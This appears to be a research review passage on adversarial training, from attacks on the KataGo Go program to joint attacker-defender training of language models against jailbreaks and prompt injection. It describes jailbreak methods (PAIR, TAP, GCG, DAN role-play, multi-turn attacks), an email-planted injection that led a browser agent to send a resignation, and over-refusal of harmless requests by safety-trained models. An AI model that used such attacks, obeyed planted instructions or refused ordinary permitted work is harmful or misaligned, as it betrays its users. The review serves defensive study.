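The figures rise after May 2023 because the last attacker was better than the one before, not because KataGo's defence got worse. The last attacker also beat the December 2023 network more often when that network searched deeply. None of the retrained attackers matched the original 97%, so the defence had some effect. The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, so it is uncertain.

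Tseng and colleagues report that this defence cut the old attacker's win rate to 0%, and that retraining the attacker brought it back to 92%, using 8% of the computing that went into training the defended program. But the table apparently shows the same attacker's win rate falling to 75% and 56% as KataGo searched more.

They also found a different kind of attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly offers the attacker two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves it prohibits. The gift attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

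In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero over 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. The next cyclic attacker won 75% of its games using the same strategy with a bigger and more oblong ring.

A human can carry out some of these attacks without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the game records and then used the oblong ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try. He needed over 20 attempts to win with a more intricate version of the cyclic attack at 512 visits, and he made the gift attack work only when KataGo was limited to one visit.

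### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few hand-picked positions may be too narrow a lesson, so Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race. They began with the undefended 2022 network and its attacker, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker until it wins again or the budget for the round runs out.

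With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. A developer who tested the final program against these past attackers would have seen good results. Tseng and colleagues instead tested it against three attackers it had not faced in training.

| Attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
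|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker, continued from the arms race | Not reported | 59% | 42% |
| New attacker, started from an early version of the original | 81% | 4% | Not reported |
| New attacker, started from the finished original | 91% | 5% | Not reported |

The attackers searched 600 visits a move, slightly more than the defender in the 512 column. Both new attackers still won most of their games against a defender with 512 visits when they searched only 64, so the extra search doesn't explain their success.

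All three used variations on the cyclic attack, moving the ring to a different part of the board or changing the shape of the group inside it. A person who knows how to defend against one version can defend against them all, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. The defence failed completely by this standard of human robustness, because nine rounds of training had not taught the program the general lesson, even though it applied to every attacker the program met.

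The program did better by the other two standards. Extra search nearly eliminated two of the three attacks, and their win rates stopped improving with further training. The program may still not be safe from them at high search levels, because an attacker can improve abruptly during training. The original cyclic attacker improved very little for several hundred days of processor time, then suddenly found the strategy that beat KataGo. The ninth-round attacker had trained only against defenders with up to 512 visits, yet its attack still worked against defenders with 65,536.

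Failed attacks are even weaker evidence of robustness when the tester has tried only a few settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 versions of one attack, which tampers with what the agent observes, on six defences for single agents. The settings that most damaged one defence were seldom the most damaging to another. A developer who reuses the attacker that broke an earlier system may therefore overestimate how robust the new one is.

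The arms race also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo network it started from. It was about 107 rating points weaker than the original, but still clearly superhuman.

### Is self-play itself the problem?

Several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt, were vulnerable to the cyclic attack. They probably all used convolutional neural networks, which combine information from small neighbouring regions of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule breaks down on large rings.

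Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals and, by their estimate, was superhuman at 65,536 visits. With that many visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against such a network, won 2.5% of games when the program had 512 visits.

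In one position, the mistake depended on a single stone. On a small 11×11 board, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a game that Black was winning. When the researchers broke White's ring by swapping one stone, the program's estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause and suspect self-play. A program that only meets opponents that match its strength and evaluate positions the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions. If both copies misjudge rings, neither loses a game because of the mistake, much as the two copies of Samuel's checkers program could not correct errors they shared.

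Some details fit this explanation. The program's vulnerability appeared early in self-play and did not appear to shrink as the program grew stronger overall. Its one loss to a professional also began with the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo had misplayed too. Wu had fixed that by starting some of KataGo's self-play games from the opening, but the transformer program's training included no such games.

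This evidence is still circumstantial, because nobody in these experiments trained an equally strong Go program by another method and attacked it in the same way. Tseng and colleagues accept that the weakness could come from deep learning in general, and that a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network with a published attack of this kind appears to be the one from May 2024. KataGo has since gained new transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says they make KataGo significantly stronger at the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That could make cyclic attacks harder, but the announcement doesn't mention them, and the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume it.

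The world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul in July 2026 (Kwon Jun-young, *Segye Ilbo*, 2026). He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026). In the second game, Shin used the Flying Dagger to settle a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by protecting his head start, not by finding an exploit, so the match is some evidence of how far ahead of humans KataGo is in normal play, but very little evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

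### What attack and defence cost

Most of the computing counted as defence went into making KataGo good at Go, so the statement that an attack used 8% of the defence's computing overstates how much computing defence needs. The full training of the May 2024 network took the equivalent of about 41,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia graphics processor, and games starting from attack positions were less than 1% of its self-play.

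The arms race gives a clearer comparison because Tseng and colleagues recorded the computation for each side separately. Over nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 processor-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Once an attack exists, blocking it takes relatively little computation. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy", and describes this as the one encouraging sign in the results.

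A defender has to find attacks before it can block them, so most of the 5,114 days should be counted as compute used for the defence. An outsider needs only one attack that the defender missed. The new attacker that won 81% at 512 visits took about 1,400 processor-days, or 5% of the compute used for the final defender, including its original training. An outsider can also build on earlier work. Retraining an existing attacker to beat the May 2024 network took only 293 more days, or 0.7% of the compute used for that network.

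Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance currently favours attackers. They think this could change if developers found varied attacks more efficiently, so that the defender could train against many more of them, or got the defender to learn more from each one. They also suggest letting a deployed program keep learning while someone tries to exploit it. A human who had lost to the ring trick a few times would start to watch for it, but KataGo keeps making the same mistake because its network is frozen.

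### Varied opponents and provable defences

If self-play fails because the opponents are too similar, a more varied group of opponents should help. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) tested this in two simple games. Czempin and Gleave trained agents against populations of opponents, then measured how long a new attacker had to train before it could exploit each agent. Population training increased that time, and larger populations tended to give more protection. The delay is useful if attacks are expensive, but the agents could still be exploited. Both games were also far simpler than Go.

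Results from a fighting game are less encouraging. Zihan Ding's 2026 doctoral thesis at Princeton, *Reinforcement Learning*, compared several training methods in *Street Fighter II*, with both players using the same character. For each method, a new attacker then trained against the best agent until the attacker stopped improving. The ranges below cover agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

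| Training method | Fresh attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 91–96% |
| Fictitious play | 95–100% |
| PSRO | 88–97% |
| League training | 94% |

The attacker beat every agent in the comparison. Training against other learners helped slightly, but the more elaborate methods were not clearly safer than letting two agents learn together, even though they produced agents that won more often. On the left side, the best league agent was rated 600 Elo points above the best agent from simple two-player learning, which corresponds to an expected score of 97%. Yet the attacker beat one of them 94% of the time and the other 96%, so the league agent's much higher average strength made almost no difference to its worst-case performance.

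However, the agents were not very strong. The game's built-in opponent could beat most of them, and humans could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. The experiment is good evidence that league training and PSRO don't automatically produce robust agents on an ordinary research budget, but it doesn't show how these methods would affect the robustness of a superhuman Go program.

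*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training method that aims for a Nash equilibrium and proves a lower bound on how well the resulting policy performs against any adversarial policy. The idea is von Neumann's minimax guarantee for equilibrium play. Such a mathematical guarantee would avoid the need to guess which attacks might come next.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the game has two players with exactly opposed interests and that training reaches the equilibrium. The bound weakens by however much the trained network falls short of equilibrium, and in Go nobody can calculate that shortfall. A self-play program like KataGo also aims for an equilibrium in principle, but the cyclic attack shows that even a superhuman program can be far from one.

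Outside zero-sum games, it's harder to define an exploit. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which players can do well together by collecting coins. An attacker rewarded only for hurting its partner stopped collecting, and every partner scored zero. No partner could have prevented this, so the zero scores weren't evidence of weakness. The researchers instead limited the attacker to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. These attackers found real weaknesses, and agents that trained against them became more robust.

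### When moves disappear

All the attackers so far acted within the rules or, in the single-agent tests, tampered with observations. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that controls the game itself and can remove some of the victim's legal moves, but must always leave at least one. Real agents might face something similar when a motor fails, a software service withdraws a function or a hostile platform disables an option.

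The main experiments used Leduc hold'em and versions of it with more cards. The victim and its opponent kept learning after the moves disappeared. The table shows the victim's average result per hand.

| Situations the victim can face | All moves available | Random removal | Removal by a trained attacker | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
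| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur emphasises that the trained attacker's advantage over random removal grows with the size of the game, from 2.2 times to 4.8 times. Nearly all of that growth comes with the first increase in size, from about 50 situations to 389. It is mostly because random removal does less harm in the larger games, while the trained attacker does only modestly more.

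The attacker does well by choosing where to intervene. Suppose the victim reaches a situation h with probability ρ(h), and that Q measures the expected result of each move there. Forcing a bad move in that situation then costs the victim roughly

ρ(h) × [Q(h, best move) − Q(h, forced move)]

A situation that comes up in 40% of hands and costs 1 chip each time is therefore a better target than one that comes up in 2% of hands and costs 5. To test whether this targeting mattered, Kujur removed moves at random from the same number of situations in the smallest Leduc game. The trained attacker did about 2.2 times as much damage as random removal.

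These losses differ somewhat from exploitability, because even perfect play would lose something in the altered game. KataGo had good replies to the cyclic attack but failed to play them, whereas a poker player who is forced to fold has no good reply. One of the victims, which used a neural version of fictitious play, did not recover with further training, probably because varied opponents and averaging over past policies can't restore a missing move.

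The attacker in the main tests was also unusually strong because it could see the victim's private card. When Kujur hid that card in the smallest Leduc game, the victim's result improved from −2.30 to −1.71 a hand, still well below the −0.98 it got under random removal. Kujur suggests extending existing defences to account for missing moves, because their current guarantees depend on the rules staying the same.

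## Does training an attacker and a defender together make language models safer?

Training an attacker and a defender together makes small language models less likely to give harmful answers, but the attacker's learning seems to contribute only a small part of this improvement. In the clearest experiment, training against an attacker that never improved achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction in harmful answers that joint training did. Some of the trained models also refuse many more harmless requests, and the published tests of them are much milder than the attacks on KataGo.

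Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Users try to get round this with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. Usually they collect successful jailbreaks, developers train the model to refuse them, and the testers start again. Joint training turns this cycle into a game between two learners, an attacker and a defender.

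### The red-teaming game

A round of the game has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plainly worded request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the request without changing the meaning. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent and a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, scores the result, and both players learn from their scores.

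Training includes harmless requests because a defender that received only harmful ones could win every round by refusing everything. One example pairs a harmful request for a program that deletes government files with a harmless request for a program that reads public government files.

That pair comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026). Liu, Jiang and colleagues first released their method, Self-RedTeam, in 2025. A single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Each player reasons before it writes, and its opponent never sees the reasoning. The judge labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

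The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses the same number for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses points for the reverse. If each part of the score is worth 1 point, the totals are as follows:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
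| Harmful | Answers, but with nothing harmful | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The attacker earns an extra reward for preserving the original meaning, so that it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one. Both players also earn a small reward for setting out their reasoning in the required format.

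### A guarantee of safety at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. A harmful answer scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores between 0 and 1. The attacker's score is always the exact opposite. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is short:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At equilibrium, no change of policy can raise its score, so its average score, v, must be at least 0.
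2. Suppose that the defender averaged less than 0 on some prompt. An attacker that sent only that prompt would push the defender's average below v.
3. At equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by changing its policy either, so there is no such prompt.

This is von Neumann's minimax guarantee with refusal as the safe strategy. The argument is valid, but each of its premises leaves something open.

The proof requires that a defender that refuses everything never score below 0, and the table above meets this premise. But a harmful answer to a harmless request also scores 0, so the guarantee wouldn't rule it out. A designer can fix this by making harmlessness worth more than correct refusal. The theorem also guarantees little about usefulness, since a model that refused every request would satisfy the guarantee.

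The proof limits only the defender's average score on each prompt, and language models choose their words partly at random. Self-RedTeam's guarantee therefore holds only in expectation, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*. For example, suppose v is 0.3 and, on some prompt, the defender gives a safe answer worth 0.5 nine times out of ten and a harmful one otherwise. Its average score is 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to use the prompt, and the equilibrium allows one harmful answer in ten. Wen and colleagues instead use subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer it might give then scores at least as well as a refusal. They acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models.

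The theorem also doesn't establish that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. During training, the defender's success rate against its own attacker settled near 100%, which they find encouraging. But the defenders in the Go arms race also usually beat the attackers they had trained against. Liu and colleagues also attacked a trained model with PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the target's replies. PAIR still succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% before training. The model may have stopped short of equilibrium, but this result doesn't prove it. An equilibrium can allow an occasional harmful answer, as the example above shows, and the judge used in training might have passed some of the answers that counted as successes for PAIR.

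The judge's reliability matters because "safe" in the theorem means only that the judge scores an answer as safe. Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had just learned one judge's quirks. They trained a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, then scored it with the original judge, WildGuard. The model did slightly better than one trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence that the models weren't just learning the quirks of one judge, although two judges can make the same mistakes.

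The extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting complicate the theorem because they are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximations to strict rules about which policies the players may use, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of these rules forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which excludes the refuse-everything policy in step 1. The proof still works if some permitted policy refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. Such a policy may exist in principle, but to follow it the defender must be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the skill the training is supposed to teach.

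### Joint training compared with fixed prompts

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem of what joint training achieves in practice. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model played only the defender against a fixed set of prompts. In both cases, they also fine-tuned the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests to preserve its conversational ability. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Lower numbers are better in the first four rows, which use jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests, and higher numbers are better in the last two, which use harmless requests.

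| Test | Original model | Defender-only training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, harmful answers | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, harmful answers | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

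Joint training did better than defender-only training on three of the four safety tests and no better on DAN, a collection of prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. The advantage was smaller on some other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rates on WildGuardTest were 17.9% for joint training and 20.2% for defender-only training, and the rates on HarmBench were almost identical. On Llama 3.1 8B, joint training was slightly worse on HarmBench. Joint training improved results most consistently on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the plain requests for training.

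The extra fine-tuning also reduced the effect of joint training. Without it, joint training cut harmful answers on DAN to 4.0%, compared with 12.2% for defender-only training. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it follows ordinary instructions, fell from 37% to 21%. Defender-only training without the fine-tuning caused a similar drop.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from having an opponent that learns. Joint training also gave the defender 50% more training examples, and the extra ones were rewritten requests that the defender-only model never saw. A defender might learn as much from requests rewritten by an attacker that never changed.

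Joint training did little to protect this model against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. X-Teaming, an automated attack of this kind, succeeded on 76% of requests before joint training and 66% afterwards. Liu and colleagues used 50 requests with ten attack plans each, so the drop was from 38 requests to 33, which could easily be chance. The drop was larger on the 3-billion-parameter model, from 88% to 62%.

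### AdvGame: separate models and swapped rewards

In December 2025, researchers at Meta released AdvGame, a different version of the game. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models with no shared parameters, and they drop the zero-sum rewards.

The AdvGame paper argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. The defender learns little about recognising harm from an attacker that does this. AdvGame instead gives each player a goal that depends on the original request.

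| Original request | What the defender gains from | What the attacker gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steering the user towards safe, related information | A direct answer |
| Harmless | A direct answer | An answer that avoids the request |

Gibberish scores badly for both players, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The defender also learns to redirect the user instead of just refusing.

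AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because Paulus and colleagues consider language models more reliable at comparisons than at giving scores out of ten. For each original request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then compares these two answers to decide which prompt was the better attack. It rejects prompts that change the meaning of the original request. Each player then trains on its winning and losing texts using a method called direct preference optimisation. For the defender, the quantity to minimise is

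−log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here w is the winning answer, l is the losing one, π is the probability that the current defender gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the defender makes winning answers more likely and losing answers less likely than the original model did. A larger β keeps the defender closer to the original model.

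AdvGame has an equilibrium, but no theorem that the equilibrium is safe. Paulus and colleagues derive that the ideal defender would give answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where R(y) is the answer's reward. They set β to 0.1, so an advantage of one point multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Harmful answers that the original model might have given become very rare at equilibrium but never impossible. This ideal defender also knows what the original request was, whereas the real one has to infer it from the attacker's disguised version.

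The next table shows how AdvGame changed two small models. The researchers ran PAIR directly against each finished model, while the other safety tests use fixed prompts.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| DAN, harmful answers | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
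| PAIR, successful attacks | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.8% | 71.8% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate on difficult requests | 55.5% | 61.3% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |

The safety gains were large, except for Llama on DAN, and the models kept their general abilities. On the same tests, Self-RedTeam reduced Qwen's harmful answers to 16.8% on HarmBench and 41.1% on WildJailbreak but made no difference on DAN.

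### How much does the learning opponent contribute?

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, the attacker learned to write prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. In another, the judge scored each answer separately. In a third, they stopped using a running average of each model's recent parameters to generate the training texts. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

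| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that never improves | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A defender trained against a fixed attacker still achieved 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Pairwise judging and averaging made much more difference than the attacker's learning did. Averaging also helped the Generals.io agent, probably because in both cases it keeps a learner from adjusting too much to its latest games.

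The attacker's learning still has some value. On that test, a defender that gives harmful answers to 8.5% of prompts is about twice as safe as one that gives them to 16.6%. These three tests use fixed prompts, so the benefit might be greater against attackers that adapt to the finished model.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. Their method, MAGIC, also uses separate models, but first trains the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests after training against a frozen version of this attacker, and to 19.8% after training against one that kept learning. But the model trained against the learning attacker also answered more of the harmless requests in XSTest, 94.5% compared with 81.2%.

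In MAGIC, training against a learning attacker rather than a frozen one made the defender refuse less often but did not make it safer. This may be because MAGIC's frozen attacker was already skilled, so the defender faced strong attacks in both cases. The two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. Together, the two experiments suggest that a developer with a good fixed attacker could get much of the safety benefit without training the attacker further.

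### Refusing harmless requests

A low rate of harmful answers means little without a test on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. The next table shows this trade-off for several methods on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. LifelongSA, another method with separate attackers and defenders, trains them in turns. Its results are for Llama 3 8B, while the others are for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B.

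| Method | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| LifelongSA | 0.1% | 11.2% |

Each safer model in this table also answers fewer harmless requests. AdvGame's Llama refused or avoided about three harmless requests in ten, compared with about one in eighty before training. These requests are unusual because they imitate the structure of a jailbreak. But the same model's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest, where harmless requests only contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process.

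Paulus and colleagues attribute the Llama defender's fall to a weak attacker. Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks are hard to write, and the Llama attacker wrote fewer good ones than the Qwen attacker did, so the Llama defender had fewer to learn from. The Qwen defender's much smaller fall, from 100% to 94.4%, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the defenders were also different models. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding ready-made examples of such requests to the training data.

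Liu and colleagues report much better results for Self-RedTeam on Llama. Their model answered 93.6% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 21.4% of the harmful ones. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy from the published code and used a different judge. Either could explain the gap, which is large enough that small differences between methods on this test deserve little weight.

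Methods without an attacker model can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training instead of rewriting its prompts. It nearly eliminated harmful answers on several tests, but it reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### The attacker left over from training

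Joint training leaves the developer with an attacker as well as a defender. Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's attacker by having it write ten prompts for each harmful request and counting a success if any of them worked. They compared it with three established methods, PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR and TAP revise prompts in response to the target's replies, while GCG uses access to the target's internals to search for effective strings of text, which are often unreadable.

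| Target | AdvGame's attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The attacker is about as effective as methods that search for a way past each target, but it only generates text in the ordinary way. Paulus and colleagues call the attacker a general-purpose tool for testing arbitrary models. These results support that claim only modestly, because both targets belong to the model families used in training.

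A tool that easily finds a chatbot's weaknesses is useful both to safety teams and to people who want to misuse the chatbot. Paulus and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the attacker, its prompts and its training records in controlled settings for authorised testing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk and plan to make users accept conditions before downloading the trained models.

Restricting the attacker is harder when one model plays both roles, because anyone who has the defender also has the attacker. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues propose telling the released model to refuse instructions that resemble the attacker's, and adding separate safety filters. They accept that this rule alone can't stop a sophisticated jailbreak. If the model's weights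 are public, a user can remove both protections.

Liu and colleagues use one model partly because two would need about twice the memory, which would prevent some researchers from using the method. They also argue that a model playing against itself can find and correct its own blind spots without overfitting to an outside attacker's habits. But two copies of a model can share a blind spot, as the copies of Samuel's checkers program did. Self-RedTeam's separate judge can catch a mistake that both players make, but only if the attacker generates a prompt that exposes it.

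Sharing parameters can also weaken the attacker. In a sample of Self-RedTeam's games, the Llama attacker refused to write an attack 25% of the time, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role. Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% of the time or less. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that training the two roles pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues reply that the attacker is only a means of improving the defender, and that Llama became safer despite the refusals.

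No experiment here isolates the effect of using separate models for the attacker and defender. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also uses numerical scores. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this version gave harmful answers to 14.9% of HarmBench prompts and 22.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% with Self-RedTeam. But the AdvGame version also had a different judge and swapped rewards, so separate models may explain only part of the difference. The stronger argument for separation is that a developer can release the defender without the attacker.

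### Attacks designed for the finished defence

Most of these results come from fixed prompts or from standard attacks run with their usual settings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests can be misleading. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

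Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. Three of the defences trained the model on example attacks. One, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of attacks in a fixed prompt-injection test and 96% of the adapted attacks. Another, Circuit Breakers, failed against every harmful request in the researchers' test.

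Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise. In image recognition, they say, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the developer searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. This is an argument for methods like Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but neither is among the 12 defences they tested. PAIR, TAP and GCG with default settings are the sort of generic test they consider inadequate, so AdvGame's 7.2% under PAIR is a lower bound on its vulnerability.

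MAGIC's results show that a single test can badly overstate a defender's safety. On WildGuardTest's fixed jailbreaks, its Qwen2.5-7B defender gave harmful answers to 2.3% of prompts, down from 36.5%. The judge for that test was the same model that had supplied the training rewards. On HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger automated method, 54.7%. X-Teaming's attacks over several turns succeeded 85.4% of the time, down from 94.9% before training. The defender did improve on all of these tests.

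Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated judges can be fooled too, so the team checked its own successful attacks by hand. This is a concern for joint training, which relies on an automated judge for every reward.

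Some defences hold up better. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a defence called the Sanitizer against an attacker that knew about it and revised its prompts over ten rounds, with only limited success. But a determined attacker could try many more rounds, and the study recommends making such adapted attacks a standard part of testing.

All the joint-training experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that Alibaba and Meta released in 2024. These models are far weaker than today's leading models, which might learn more general defences from the same game but would also face more capable attackers.

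### OpenAI's automated attacker

At least one large developer, OpenAI, trains a deployed agent against an automated attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this training for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. The agent can view pages, click and type on a user's behalf, but it may follow instructions hidden in a page or email instead of the user's.

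OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, so it learns from its own successes and failures. According to ITPro, the company then trains updated versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently work. This method resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiters more than Self-RedTeam's self-play.

The attacker has found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported, according to Tech Digest. In one demonstration, it planted instructions in an email, and the agent sent a resignation message instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI said its updated safeguards detected and blocked this attack.

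That is good evidence that a trained attacker can find faults people miss, but much weaker evidence that the agent has become hard to attack. Tech Digest also reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

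## What has it achieved in network security and military defence?

Software has used game theory to schedule real security patrols since 2007, but it calculated the schedules rather than learning them. Agents trained against opponents have done well in simulated networks and simulated air combat, and related agents have flown a real fighter jet. The trained network defenders did much worse when the attacker changed, and no such defender is known to have protected a real network.

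### Random patrols at airports and ports

Suppose a guard can protect either an airport terminal or a car park each day. An attacker gains 4 from a successful attack on the terminal, 2 from one on the car park, and nothing from attacking the guarded site. The attacker can watch for months and learn how often the guard protects each site, but can't tell where the guard will be on a given day.

If the guard protects the terminal with probability p, an attack there earns 4(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the car park earns 2p. The defender wants to minimise the larger of these numbers, which happens when they are equal, at p = 2/3.

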